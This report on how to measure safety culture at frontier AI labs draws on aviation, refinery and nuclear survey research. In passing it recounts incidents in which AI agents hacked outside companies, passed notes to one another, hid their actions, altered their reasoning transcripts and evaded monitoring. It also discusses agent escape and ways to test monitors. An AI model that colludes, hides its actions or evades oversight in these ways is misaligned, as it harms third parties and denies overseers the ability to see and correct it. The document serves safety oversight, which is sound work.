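# Measuring safety culture at frontier AI developers

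## What safety culture is, how it is measured, and what differs at an AI lab

Safety culture is the shared habits and expectations that determine how an organization acts when safety conflicts with other goals, such as speed, cost or the wishes of a senior manager. The term comes from nuclear power. Operators and regulators of nuclear plants, refineries, airlines and hospitals have tried for decades to measure it with questionnaires, interviews and counts of reported problems. Frontier AI developers, or AI labs, are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Former employees have said publicly that other goals take priority over safety at these companies, and the companies disagree. So far, outsiders have little evidence beyond these conflicting accounts.

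### The dispute over OpenAI

On October 3, 2026, *The Atlantic* published David Robinson's essay "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken". Robinson had worked at OpenAI for more than three years. According to Financial Express, he helped draft its preparedness framework, the company's policy on dangerous model capabilities, and oversaw the safety reports for 12 model launches. He objected to what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, in which the company releases a system and strengthens the safeguards when problems appear. Robinson wrote that labs need to run like nuclear plants or busy airports, "with layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning", so that one person's mistake does not lead to disaster.

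In a WBOI radio interview, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*, Robinson said that iterative deployment had worked well for chatbots but, in his view, was no longer good enough once OpenAI had agents that take actions in the world. He gave the example of an aircraft mechanic who has slept badly and checks the wrong box. Aviation has fail-safes for that kind of mistake, but AI labs don't yet.

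OpenAI replied that it makes sure its models do not become more capable than it can safely manage, and that "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down". According to *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026), a spokesperson also said the company is tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving live monitoring of its models.

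Robinson's and OpenAI's accounts barely overlap, because Robinson describes habits and OpenAI lists actions. A pause in training after an incident is consistent with either account, since a careful company would pause, and so would one that repairs its safeguards only after something has gone wrong. Incidents don't establish which account is right either. Robinson called the July 2026 attack by OpenAI agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, typical of the industry given how fast and flexibly people work, but one intrusion can have many causes.

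People who resign in protest are not a random sample of staff, and neither are spokespeople, so their testimony may not be representative. Jan Leike, who co-led an OpenAI safety team, left in 2024 and said that safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (Fortune, 2025). The more recent resignation, over two years later, came with much the same complaint, but no public data show whether the culture got better or worse in between.

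Robinson says OpenAI lacks safety specialists from aviation and nuclear power, according to *Ekspert od bezpieczeństwa OpenAI* in the Polish magazine Wprost. A headcount would confirm or refute this. Testing his larger claim, that the company is not as careful as it needs to be, requires evidence about how hundreds of people behave under pressure.

The obvious first step is to survey the staff who stayed. As of October 2026, no AI lab appears to have published a safety culture survey of its own employees, though a lab may well have run one without publishing the results. Labs do publish long documents about their models' tests and safeguards, including the kind Robinson oversaw, but these describe the models rather than the lab's safety culture.

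Withholding the results of a safety culture survey would not be unusual. In late 2019, after two crashes of the Boeing 737 Max 8, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) surveyed the roughly 7,000 people in its aviation safety office and did not release the results. Excerpts leaked to the press in 2020, and Congress then required a survey every year. *Emerging Hazards in Commercial Aviation* (2022), a report by a committee of the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, recounts the episode from the press excerpts because the committee had not seen the survey.

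About a quarter of the office responded. Nearly half of the respondents, or roughly one in eight of the whole office, disagreed that the FAA makes data-driven safety decisions regardless of external pressure. The rest of the staff may have been content, leaving the FAA with an unhappy minority, or they may have been afraid to answer, which would be a much larger problem. The percentage alone doesn't show which. The comments are more informative, and in one of them an employee described meetings with Boeing as "showing up to a knife fight with Nerf weapons".

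### Culture and climate

Strictly, the FAA measured safety climate, which is what staff say about safety in their workplace at one moment. The psychologist Dov Zohar introduced the concept in 1980. He gave a 40-item questionnaire to workers in 20 Israeli industrial companies and found that people in the same company tended to agree with one another, so the answers described the workplace and not only each respondent's mood. Inspectors also judged safety programs more effective at companies with higher scores. The scores depended most on how workers saw management's attitude to safety and how relevant they thought safety was to production.

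The term "safety culture" came into use separately, in a 1986 report on the Chernobyl accident by the International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG), a panel that advises the International Atomic Energy Agency. INSAG-4, a 1991 report by the same group, defined it as the characteristics and attitudes in organizations and individuals that make nuclear safety an overriding priority and ensure that each safety issue gets the attention it deserves.

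Chernobyl shows why the panel wanted a word for this. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, a paper on what AI developers could learn from past disasters, describe how a planned safety test slipped many hours into the night so that the plant could keep supplying factories with end-of-quarter quotas to meet. The late shift then ran the test in a hazardous condition that the operators did not recognize. Production had won a conflict with safety without anyone having to announce it. (Robinson's appeal to nuclear plants is therefore an appeal to what the industry learned afterwards.)

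The difference between climate and culture matters for measurement because much of a culture is hard for its members to see. Edgar Schein, whose account of organizational culture the National Academies committee adopts, distinguished a culture's visible features, the values people profess, and the assumptions they take for granted. A questionnaire measures professed values fairly well, but it is poor at detecting assumptions that staff would struggle to put into words, such as an unstated belief that a launch date never moves.

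### Three ways to measure it

Questionnaires are the cheapest method. Standard ones exist, staff can answer anonymously, and an organization can repeat them to follow a trend. The FAA survey has a typical weakness, which is that it records surface impressions from the people willing to give them. Wording also matters a lot. The National Academies committee favored questions about how management handles trade-offs between safety and other goals. Hardly anyone at an AI lab would deny that the leadership cares about safety, but staff would have to think more carefully about a question on what happened the last time an evaluation team asked for another week.

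Behavioral indicators are records of what people do. For example, after the leak the FAA set up a voluntary, non-punitive system for staff to report safety concerns. By January 2022 the system had received about 400 reports, so at most 6% of the office had used it. A high count can mean that the office has many problems or that staff trust the system enough to use it, and a low count is ambiguous in the same way. Organizations also track missed audits, failures to follow procedures and staff turnover.

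Many of these systems depend on reports of near misses, events that could have caused serious harm but did not. Near misses are useful because they are far more common than disasters, but staff have to choose to report them. At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (2025), Cristina Banks of the University of California, Berkeley, pointed out that rewarding people for being accident-free can teach them not to report. At the same workshop, Amy Edmondson of Harvard Business School said that people also keep quiet because of steep hierarchies and the fear of looking incompetent or negative.

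Qualitative studies use interviews, observation and close reading of documents. The best-known example is Diane Vaughan's 1996 study of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart after launch in 1986. A few engineers had warned repeatedly about launching in cold weather. Vaughan traced how NASA and its contractor had come to accept degraded states as normal because nothing visibly bad had followed from them, a process she called the normalization of deviance. A questionnaire would probably have missed this, since the people involved would have said, sincerely, that they took safety seriously. Qualitative studies are also slow, expensive and hard to replicate, which makes it difficult to compare results between companies.

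The National Academies committee recommends combining methods. A survey shows which departments score low, focus groups give examples that explain the low scores, and observers check the answers against how people work.

Any of these measures can be a leading indicator, meaning a measure of conditions or behavior taken before harm occurs. A count of injuries or explosions is a lagging indicator, because the harm has already happened. Managers want leading indicators, but a leading indicator is useful only if it predicts the harm in question, and that has to be shown. Evidence that a measure tracks what it is meant to track is called validation, and the independent outcome used for the check is the criterion. Zohar's criterion was the inspectors' judgment. In a 2009 study of airline pilots, which the committee cites, the criterion was errors in flight operations. Pilots who saw a genuine commitment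 to safety in their company made fewer errors during safety audits.

In meta-analyses, safety culture predicts both safe behavior and accidents. But the committee warns that this research has mostly concerned personal safety, which means protecting individuals from frequent, small accidents such as falls and cuts. Much less of it concerns process safety, which means preventing rare, large failures such as an explosion. AI labs are worried about the second kind, and have had too few catastrophic outcomes to test whether an indicator predicts them.

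### What differs at an AI lab

AI labs do research, so departures from procedure are harder to interpret than at a refinery, where operations have a normal state and a departure is already a warning. A team training a new model expects surprises and often writes the procedure as it goes, so a count of deviations would mix carelessness with ordinary discovery. Questions about whether staff follow the rules have the same problem when the rules are only a month old.

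The hazard also changes while people are measuring it. Robinson's argument depends on this change. He says the habits that suited chatbots became inadequate when the same company began to build agents, and he told his interviewer that the need for rigor had grown greatly within a few months. If he is right, a lab could get the same survey score two years running and be much less safe in the second year. The score describes how people behave, but deciding whether that behavior is good enough for the current model takes a separate judgment.

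In a team of eight, one person's answer can change a survey result by 12.5 percentage points, and a manager who sees the results by team can often guess who wrote what. A critic at the FAA was harder to identify among 7,000 colleagues. Frontier AI researchers are also highly paid, often partly in company shares, which gives them a personal stake in how the company looks.

Finally, an AI lab's failures may harm outsiders rather than its own staff. Workers at a chemical plant are usually close to any explosion, so their wish to avoid injury supports a good safety culture. OpenAI's agents were able to break into another company without physically endangering anyone at OpenAI. A lab's employees can feel safe at work, and say so in a survey, while the risk to everyone else rises. In this respect, the FAA's safety office is a closer comparison than a refinery, because its staff are office workers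 who judge a product that could kill strangers, under pressure from companies with deadlines.

Kroll and colleagues think AI developers wrongly treat their technology as too novel for the older safety sciences to apply. They find the familiar preconditions of disaster (constant rush, suppression of bad news, weak internal controls) throughout the technology industry. They seem right about the causes, but an AI lab would still have to rewrite and revalidate the items in a questionnaire written for people who handle chemicals.

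### Culture is not a component to install

The sociologist Susan Silbey raised a deeper objection in 2009, which Kroll and colleagues take up. She warned that engineers tend to treat culture as an instrument that an organization can install, like an operating system. Kroll and colleagues instead describe culture as a product of history and power that shapes which actions people regard as possible or legitimate. Culture may let a junior pilot overrule a senior one, but whether that decision stands depends on whether the organization has already decided to accept a short-term loss to avoid a catastrophe.

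This bears on Robinson's proposal because a lab could hire a dozen nuclear engineers and copy the nuclear industry's checklists, yet change very little if the engineers have no say over a launch. Kroll and colleagues make a similar point about official dissenters. In experiments, appointed devil's advocates had limited effect when their dissent was not authentic or when the group saw it as a formality.

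The objection also applies to measurement, though less strongly. It means a lab can't assume that raising its culture score by ten points would reduce risk by a known amount, and no study of AI labs supports that assumption. But a score can still describe an organization, even if changing the score would not reliably change the risk. A survey can show that one team finds it much harder to raise concerns than another, or that staff see a gap between what managers say about safety and what they do. Records can show how often a concern changed a decision, which is close to what Kroll and colleagues themselves consider decisive.

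In one of their cases, the risk department of Silicon Valley Bank ran a stress test that revealed the bank's exposure to rising interest rates, and responded by changing core assumptions in the model. About two and a half years later, bond losses tied to rising rates set off the run that destroyed the bank. The staff had done the test properly and the result was correct. Well before the collapse, a reviewer with access to the files could have seen both the bad result and the revised assumptions. The equivalent at an AI lab would be changing an evaluation or its pass mark after a model fails. An assessor could count how often that happens and ask who approved each change.

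## The Texas City refinery explosion: personal safety measured, process safety missed

An explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, killed 15 people and injured 180 on March 23, 2005. BP had measured safety at the site for years, and the figure its managers trusted most, the worker injury rate, was improving. Investigators later documented which figures the managers relied on and which available ones they neglected, so the case is a useful guide to what an AI lab should measure.

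### How the tower overflowed

According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), operators were restarting a unit after maintenance. They pumped flammable liquid into a 170-foot distillation tower for more than three hours without letting any out, contrary to the startup procedure. The tower's level gauge covered only part of the bottom nine feet. At 1:04 p.m. the control room display showed about 8 feet of liquid, but the true level was 158 feet. A separate high-level alarm never sounded.

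The liquid overflowed and escaped through relief valves into a drum whose stack opened straight to the air. Neither BP nor Amoco, the refinery's previous owner, had connected the drum to a flare that would burn off escaping vapor. The liquid shot out of the stack and evaporated into a cloud, which exploded, probably because an idling pickup truck backfired. All 15 people killed were contractors working in or near temporary trailers, which BP had placed as close as 121 feet from the drum.

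The refinery had many warnings before the explosion. In more than three-quarters of the tower's startups over the previous five years, the liquid had risen above the gauge's range. Operators didn't report this, and managers didn't look for it in the computer records. The same stack had also released flammable material eight times before. BP and Amoco investigated at most two of those releases as safety incidents (the Chemical Safety Board reports zero in its summary and two in a later chapter).

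### Why the injury rate reassured BP

BP judged safety mainly by its recordable injury rate, the number of injuries and illnesses per 100 full-time workers in a year. This rate measures personal safety, which BP had become fairly good at. In July 2004, managers at Texas City told a visiting BP executive that the site's rate was its "best ever". Three workers died at the refinery that year, but a death counted the same in BP's rate as an injury that needed stitches.

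Process safety was getting worse. Losses of containment, in which material escapes from its pipe or vessel, rose from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004. The refinery also tracked the share of process safety fixes it had closed, which fell from 95% to 79% over the same period, against a target of 90%. BP had dropped this measure from its bonus formula in 2003, and the refinery's process safety manager said the share had fallen since then. The bonus change may well have caused the fall, although a staff shortage could also have done so.

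BP raised the site's bonuses despite the three deaths. Its vice president for refining safety said executives had considered intervening further at Texas City but held back because injury rates were improving. The injury rate was therefore worse than uninformative, because it gave executives a reason not to act.

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which enforces US workplace safety law, made much the same mistake by concentrating its inspections on sites with high injury rates. It found 301 willful violations at Texas City only after the explosion.

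BP also had a safety culture survey. In late 2004 the refinery's manager hired a consultancy, the Telos Group, which surveyed 1,080 employees and interviewed 112. Telos reported in January 2005 that there was "an exceptional degree of fear of catastrophic incidents", and its consultants said they had never seen such worry among the people "closest to the valve". Workers thought their managers cared too much about seat belts and too little about explosions. Telos's explanation was that injuries counted against a manager right away, whereas the results of neglected maintenance might only appear under a successor.

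The site's leaders accepted the findings and presented them to senior BP executives in February. On March 17, six days before the explosion, the refinery manager summarized the findings for all supervisors and added that safety performance so far that year "may be the best ever".

The staff knew about the danger and told outsiders when asked, which is somewhat encouraging for surveys. But this doesn't validate the survey, because nobody gave the same questions to similar refineries that didn't explode. The survey also led to little change in the two months before the explosion. BP's head office had ordered a 25% budget cut for 2005, and the refinery manager had won back less than half of it. An AI lab planning a survey should decide beforehand who will get the results, and whether those people can delay a launch or pay for fixes.

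### The Baker Panel's survey

In August 2005 the Chemical Safety Board urged BP to commission an outside review of its safety culture. BP set up the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), known as the Baker Panel after its chairman, former US Secretary of State James A. Baker III. The panel looked for an existing questionnaire on process safety, found none that suited its needs, and wrote its own.

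In May 2006, 7,451 of the 10,298 employees and contractors at BP's five US refineries filled in the panel's survey. The overall response rate was 72%, nearly three times that of the FAA survey, and ranged from 65% at Whiting, Indiana, to 76% at Texas City. To encourage responses, the panel had teams visit each refinery, show a video featuring the president of the steelworkers' union, among others, and offer paper forms, which most respondents used. Paper forms would also be worth offering at an AI lab, because the employer can log almost everything its staff do on a computer.

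The survey's introduction defined process safety and excluded slips, falls and hard hats from its scope. The 65 items were in six groups: reporting, commitment to process safety, supervisors, procedures and equipment, workers' power to act, and training. Agreement was the good answer to some items, such as "Operational pressures do not lead to cutting corners where process safety is concerned". It was the bad answer to others, such as a statement that the respondent's supervisor sometimes asks for an unsafe process to run. Respondents therefore could not get a perfect score by giving the same answer throughout.

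The panel had no earlier results and no other company to compare with, so it set its own thresholds. It generally regarded an item as healthy when more than 80% of answers were positive, and wanted BP's managers to pay particular attention when more than 25% were negative. These thresholds are judgments, but the reasoning behind them is sound. A 60% positive score may be acceptable on whether people like their boss, but it is much more worrying on whether they feel able to raise a concern about an explosion.

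The Baker Panel drew on more than 700 interviews as well as the survey, and found that the refineries differed a lot. It described the environment at Cherry Point, in Washington State, as very positive, open and trusting, and the one at Carson, in California, as generally so. It concluded that BP had not established such an environment at Texas City, Toledo or Whiting, although Texas City and Whiting seemed to be improving. But it also found that people tolerated serious departures from safe practice at all five refineries, even Cherry Point.

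The panel also broke down the answers by job, so it could compare operators with operations managers at the same site. The Telos findings suggest why this is useful, since an average for the whole of Texas City would have combined people who feared an explosion with managers whom the injury rate had reassured. At an AI lab, the equivalent comparison would be between the engineers who run agents and the executives who approve launches. Small groups make such comparisons difficult. The panel published nothing about groups of fewer than 15 people, and largely for that reason it left three of its nine main job groups out of the individual comparisons.

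Few companies seem to have copied the survey, even though it was public. Two years after the panel published, Rodriguez and colleagues questioned 384 subscribers to a process safety mailing list for *The Impact of the BP Baker Report* (2011). Respondents believed the panel's findings applied to plants outside BP, but said that few organizations had used the questionnaire. So there is little data on whether low scores predict accidents. Toledo, one of the three weaker sites, later had a fatal release and fire, which the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Investigation Digest* (2025) discusses alongside Texas City, but one accident years later is thin evidence that the scores were predictive.

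### Four tiers of process safety indicators

Texas City also led to a standard for counting process safety events. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Status Change Summary*, the agency recommended that the American Petroleum Institute (API), a trade association, develop one jointly with the United Steelworkers union. Slides that Keim presented for the API show that the steelworkers and two other unions withdrew from the drafting committee in 2009. The API published the standard the next year. By then the industry had accepted the accident's main lesson, and Keim testified that excellent personal safety statistics do not indicate process safety.

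The American Petroleum Institute's *Recommended Practice 754*, now in its third edition, has four tiers:

- **Tier 1** covers losses of containment with serious consequences, such as the 2005 explosion.
- **Tier 2** covers losses of containment with lesser consequences. Some of the earlier releases from the Texas City stack would probably belong here.
- **Tier 3** covers challenges to safety systems, in which something puts a barrier to the test. A tower that fills past the range of its gauge, without any release, would be an example.
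- **Tier 4** covers operating discipline and management systems. It can reveal weak barriers that nothing has tested yet, for example through a count of overdue inspections.

The lower tiers matter because a single barrier may fail without anyone noticing until a second or third one fails too, a risk the National Academies noted in a study of plants that destroy chemical weapons. Each barrier therefore needs its own measure.

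Tiers 1 and 2 have standard definitions and suit public reporting. Each company defines its own measures for Tiers 3 and 4 and uses them internally. This lets a refinery choose measures that fit its equipment, and staff may be more candid if the numbers stay inside the company. But outsiders can compare companies only on events that have already done some harm. If AI labs adopted the same split, the public would learn about an agent's escape but not about the delay in repairs that made it possible.

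### What an AI lab would count

AI labs have their own equivalents of the injury rate. A lab can count how often its public model refuses dangerous requests, how many employees have completed their safety training, or how many user complaints it closed this month. Like injuries, these events happen often, so the figures change quickly and a manager can improve them within a quarter. They are worth tracking, because a model can do real harm by helping a single user hurt someone. But none of them measures whether an agent can get out of a test environment, or whether a thief could copy the model's weights, the learned numbers needed to run it.

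Process safety at an AI lab would mean containing test environments, monitoring the agents it uses internally, protecting the weights, and finishing safety fixes on time. Some evidence suggests that labs are weak here. Gioino (2026), in *'We can't trust them completely'*, reported on a briefing where Alan Chan, a researcher at the AI policy think tank GovAI, said that models inside the labs haven't necessarily had much safety testing and that labs have not deployed internal safeguards. He thought this was potentially a factor in some recent incidents but didn't name one.

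According to Gioino, OpenAI acknowledged deliberately leaving safeguards off for the test that led to the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic said that when its Claude models hacked three companies during testing, they were running without the public versions' monitoring and classifiers (filters that detect dangerous content). Refusal rates on the public models could still have been excellent when these incidents happened.

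Staff sometimes have good reason to switch off a safeguard. A refinery may have to take an alarm out of service to repair it, and a lab that wants to know the worst a model can do has to test it without the refusals that would hide its dangerous capabilities. Counting every disabled safeguard would therefore penalize careful testing. An assessor should count only those that staff disabled without approval, without another barrier in place, or for longer than agreed.

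The table below applies the API's tiers to an AI lab. It is an original illustration, not part of the API standard, and a lab would have to set its own thresholds.

| Tier | At a refinery | At an AI lab (illustration) | How the count could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Loss of containment with serious consequences | An agent escapes and does serious damage outside the lab, or an intruder copies the weights of a leading model | Zero may mean good luck, or an event that nobody detected |
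| 2 | Loss of containment with lesser consequences | An agent reaches an outside system without permission but does little damage | Managers can argue a serious event down to this tier |
| 3 | Challenge to a safety system | An agent tries to leave its test environment and the last barrier stops it, or monitoring fails while agents are running | Better monitoring raises the count |
| 4 | Operating discipline and management systems | Overdue containment fixes, hours of unmonitored agent activity, safeguards still off after their agreed end date | Staff can close a fix on paper, or keep extending the deadline |

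The Hugging Face attack would fall into Tier 1 or Tier 2, depending on where the lab set the threshold. According to Gioino, the agents had passed notes to one another for months beforehand. The note-passing would probably have been a Tier 3 event if anyone had caught it, and it resembles the high liquid levels in earlier startups at Texas City.

A lab would also need to choose a denominator for its event rate. OSHA's injury rate uses hours worked by people, which makes little sense when agents do much of the work. Hours of agent activity would be a better denominator for Tier 3 events, since a lab that doubles its number of agents should expect more events even if its practices stay the same.

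Records can supply most of the Tier 4 data, and a survey can then show whether staff's experience matches them. Four of the Baker Panel's items on slow repairs and disabled safeguards would be fairly easy to adapt. The versions on the right are again untested illustrations.

| What the Baker item covers | Possible statement for AI lab staff |
|---|---|
| Whether disabled or failed safety devices return to service as soon as possible | "When we switch off a safeguard for a test, we switch it back on as soon as the test ends." |
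| Whether managers promptly correct unsafe conditions that someone has reported | "Managers fix reported gaps in containment or monitoring by the date they promised." |
| Whether workers work around safety concerns instead of reporting them | "People on my team sometimes bypass a security or monitoring control to keep an experiment running." |
| Whether operators can shut down a process when a safety device fails | "If monitoring fails, I can stop a group of agents without asking a manager first." |

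The panel's survey used one middle option for both "do not know" and "do not have an opinion", and an AI lab should offer these as separate answers. If a third of the people who run agents don't know whether safeguards come back on after a test, that is itself a finding. The lab should also check answers to the first statement against its logs. If nearly everyone agrees with it but the logs show dozens of safeguards still off, the staff are either badly informed or guarded in their answers.

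### Where the comparison breaks down

BP failed to act on a hazard that some of its own people understood. The Texas City tower had a volume of about 154,800 gallons, and engineers understood how the liquid inside it burned. In 2002, BP's engineers proposed connecting the stack to a flare, but the company chose a cheaper option.

An AI lab may not understand the hazard. It learns what a model can do by testing it, and tests can miss capabilities. Chan argued that the evaluations that labs publish before a release may not represent how the models are used. If a lab doesn't know what a model can do, it can't judge with much confidence how strong the barriers need to be.

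Unlike the flammable liquid at Texas City, an AI agent can also interfere with the measurement. Chan's colleague Sam Manning said that the agents in the Hugging Face incident tried to hide what they had done and alter the transcripts of their reasoning. OpenAI's monitoring failed to flag what they were doing. If more capable models are better at hiding their actions, the number of recorded Tier 3 events could fall while the danger grows. To check whether a month with few recorded events really had few, a lab could plant harmless misbehavior and see whether its monitors catch it.

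Still, the contrast with refineries is smaller than it first appears. The operators at Texas City didn't know how full their tower was either, because the display was wrong by 150 feet. The refinery had started the unit despite earlier reports that the level indicator was faulty, and nobody had to predict the explosion to see that it needed repair. Similarly, a lab can know that a monitor was off or that a containment fix is three months late without knowing everything a model can do.

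Tier 4 therefore applies to AI labs better than the other tiers, though it is also the easiest to satisfy with paperwork. The Chemical Safety Board found that staff at Texas City had checked off critical startup steps without completing them. A lab that counts closed fixes should have someone outside the team test whether a sample of them work.

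## Nuclear plant surveys: validating a culture measure when accidents are rare

Researchers can study whether survey scores predict safety more easily at US nuclear plants than at refineries, because nearly all the plants took part in one safety culture survey in 2010 and the industry already kept detailed records of each plant's performance. *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance* (Morrow, Koves and Barnes, 2014) compared the survey scores with those records. Morrow and Barnes worked at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates US plants. Koves worked at the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), an industry body that owned the survey data and shared them with the NRC under an agreement.

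### What the nuclear study compared

The organizers picked about 100 people at random from each site, 6,333 in all, and emailed them a link. Just under half responded. After removing incomplete questionnaires, Morrow and colleagues had 2,876 responses from 63 sites, which were 97% of the sites in operation. Random selection and a higher response rate gave them a better sample than the FAA had in 2019, although participation was still voluntary.

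People rated each statement on a seven-point scale or marked that they didn't know. The researchers cut the 110 statements to 60 by dropping those that many people had skipped, that repeated others or that fitted poorly with the rest. They used factor analysis, a statistical method that groups statements people tend to answer alike, and found nine factors: management commitment, willingness to raise concerns, decision-making, supervisors' responsibility for safety, questioning attitude, safety communication, personal responsibility, the priority of safety over production, and the quality of training. "Questioning attitude" covers whether staff promptly notice and report conditions that could affect safety.

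No US plant melted down in 2010 or 2011, so their criteria were 11 lesser outcomes that the NRC and INPO already tracked. One was the unplanned scram, an immediate reactor shutdown, usually in response to something unexpected. Sites averaged about one per 7,000 hours of reactor operation in 2010. Several others came from NRC inspections, in which inspectors can attribute a finding to a plant-wide weakness such as poor human performance. The NRC also counts allegations, safety complaints that people bring to it directly.

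The table gives the correlation between a site's overall survey score and each outcome. A negative number means sites with higher scores had fewer problems. Correlations in bold are statistically significant at the 5% level.

| Outcome | Same year (2010) | Following year (2011) |
|---|---|---|
| Unplanned reactor shutdowns | **−.37** | **−.27** |
| Allegations to the NRC | −.21 | **−.36** |
| Inspection findings with a plant-wide cause, total | **−.39** | −.20 |
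| Findings on human performance | **−.28** | −.12 |
| Findings on identifying and fixing problems | **−.37** | **−.27** |
| Recurring themes in findings that concerned the NRC | −.23 | **−.26** |
| Level of NRC oversight | −.23 | **−.30** |
| Chemical impurities in plant systems | **−.27** | **−.45** |
| Human error rate | **−.36** | −.22 |
| Production lost to unplanned events | −.11 | **−.31** |
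| Worker injury rate | .01 | −.25 |

### Which correlations held a year later

Three correlations were significant in both years: those with unplanned shutdowns, findings on identifying and fixing problems, and chemical impurities. Four others were significant only in 2011, and three only in the earlier year.

The 2011 results are more useful than the 2010 results. The survey ran from June to August 2010, so the 2010 figures include shutdowns that had already happened, and staff who went through one in the spring may have rated their plant lower because of it. Shutdowns in 2011 came too late to affect the ratings. But a plant with problems one year often still has them the next, and Morrow and colleagues did not adjust the 2011 results for performance in 2010. The survey may therefore have added little to what plant records already showed.

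The correlations are also modest. Squaring them shows that the survey shared about 7% of its variation with the next year's shutdowns and 20% with the next year's chemistry. Studies in other industries have found similar correlations for injuries. Correlations of this size suggest that the survey measured something real, but a manager could not use it to forecast shutdowns at one plant.

Some of the significant results may be due to chance. If the survey were unrelated to the outcomes, about one of the table's 22 correlations would be significant by chance, but 13 were. Morrow and colleagues report no correction for the number of tests. A strict one (Bonferroni's) would require a correlation of about .38, which only two of the 22 exceed, though it is probably too harsh here because many of the outcomes overlap. The general relationship seems real, but relying on any single number in the table,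 or on the exact list of correlations that lasted, would be unwise.

Another weakness is that some of the criteria partly measure culture themselves. According to the NRC's *Safety Culture and Nuclear Reactors*, the agency strengthened its inspections to detect weak safety culture after a degraded reactor vessel head was discovered at the Davis-Besse plant in 2002. An inspector who thinks a plant has a poor culture may attribute more findings to it. Allegations have a similar problem, since people who report in a survey that their managers ignore concerns might also complain to the NRC. This overlap may be part of the reason the nine factors together explained 48% of the variation in allegations a year later (39% after adjusting for the number of factors), much more than for any other outcome in 2011.

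Shutdowns, water chemistry and lost production depend much less on anyone's opinion of the plant, so they are stronger evidence. But the study did not test whether plants with more unplanned shutdowns are more likely to have a meltdown, and a shutdown is also a sign that the safety system worked.

The worker injury rate was the only outcome that did not correlate significantly with the overall score in either year, although the correlation was close to significant in 2011. This fits what happened at Texas City, where the injury rate improved while process safety got worse.

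### Why AI labs would wait decades for the same test

AI labs don't have 63 sites to compare or a regulator that counts their shutdowns. Suppose a survey gives four labs high scores and four labs low ones, and the high-scoring labs really are safer. Each high-scoring lab has a true rate of 0.02 catastrophes a year (one every 50 years), and each low-scoring lab has a rate of 0.1 (one every ten years). These rates are illustrative, but a fivefold difference is large enough that a regulator would want to know about it.

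Together the labs would average 4 × 0.02 + 4 × 0.1 = 0.48 catastrophes a year. If the survey were worthless, each catastrophe would be equally likely to happen in either group. If it were accurate, on average five-sixths of them (0.4 out of 0.48) would happen at the low-scoring labs.

In a one-sided test at the 5% level, an analyst accepts the survey only if low-scoring labs have so many of the catastrophes that such a result would happen by luck less than 5% of the time. With 13 catastrophes, at least 10 must be at low-scoring labs, which would happen by luck 4.6% of the time. If the survey is right, the analyst has about an 84% chance of seeing 10 or more. With five catastrophes, all five must be at low-scoring labs, and the chance of that is only 40% even if the survey is right.

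At 0.48 a year, 13 catastrophes would take about 27 years. (An industry that had caused 13 catastrophes would have more urgent reasons to change than a survey result.)

Even this is optimistic, because it assumes the survey sorts the labs perfectly. If it put one safe lab and one dangerous lab in the wrong groups, the low-scoring group would have two-thirds of the catastrophes instead of five-sixths. A test of similar power would then need about 60 catastrophes, which would take 125 years.

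More frequent outcomes would shorten the wait, but there would still be only eight labs. There are 70 ways to divide eight labs into two groups of four. So even if someone knew every lab's true catastrophe rate, a worthless survey would have a 1 in 70 chance of perfectly separating the four safer labs from the four riskier ones, and a 24% chance of getting at least three out of four right in each group. Only a perfect sort would be statistically significant at the 5% level.

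Correlations have the same problem. With 63 sites, a correlation of about .25 is statistically significant. With eight labs, it would have to reach .71, but the highest correlation for the nuclear survey's overall score was .45. There are fewer frontier AI developers than the 13 offshore oil and gas installations in a 2003 study that Morrow and colleagues mention. In that study, the correlations with accidents were in the expected direction but were not significant because there were too few installations.

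Labs also change too fast for decades of data to be useful. A nuclear plant ran the same reactor in 2011 that its staff had described in 2010. Within a year, an AI lab can replace its main model more than once, reorganize its safety teams and hire many new people. *The Development and Implementation of a Safety Culture Survey* (Worthington, Hu et al., 2024), which describes a survey written for the FAA, recommends repeating the survey every year or two, partly because an improvement in safety culture can appear up to two years after the action that caused it. By then, an AI lab's staff would be answering questions about different models.

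Finally, research groups rarely repeat a task often enough to calculate a meaningful rate. The NRC can count shutdowns per 7,000 hours because a reactor does much the same thing in each of those hours. A lab may train only a few large models in a year, with different data, tools and safeguards each time. If two of its three training runs have serious problems, the next one doesn't necessarily have a 67% chance of serious problems.

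### What a lab could use instead of catastrophes

Researchers can still check a survey against other evidence, although each kind supports a narrower claim than "labs with low scores have more catastrophes".

Intermediate outcomes, such as the nuclear study's shutdowns, are the most obvious choice. At an AI lab they could include Tier 4 measures such as overdue containment fixes, or evaluations that staff finished only after the launch they were meant to inform. A lab could also compare its teams with one another, which gets around the shortage of labs. In a 2000 study described by Morrow and colleagues, Zohar compared work groups within one manufacturing company and found that a group's safety climate predicted its minor injuries over five months. But comparing teams can't show whether one lab is safer than another, since all the teams answer to the same executives. Even if a survey predicts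 intermediate outcomes such as late fixes, it may not predict catastrophes.

A lab could also survey groups that are known to differ, such as a team that outside auditors have praised and one they have criticized. If both got the same score, the questionnaire would be of little use. A difference would be weaker evidence that it works, because the teams probably also differ in profession, workload and seniority. Worthington and colleagues cite research in which managers rated safety culture higher than their staff did, so one team might score higher because it has more managers. The nuclear study includes a rough version of this test, because the NRC assigns each plant one of five levels of oversight based on its performance. The survey's overall score was not significantly related to that level in 2010 and was modestly related to it in 2011.

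Agreement between methods is more convincing the less they have in common. The National Academies committee's 2022 report cites studies in which hospitals whose front-line workers described more alertness to risk also made fewer errors. This evidence would be weaker if the same workers had described both the alertness and the errors. At an AI lab, interviewers who have already read the survey results may interpret staff's answers to fit them. Staff who are guarded in the survey may be equally guarded in an interview, and the two methods would then agree and both be wrong. Computer logs don't depend on how candid staff are, but they cover only what the lab decided to record.

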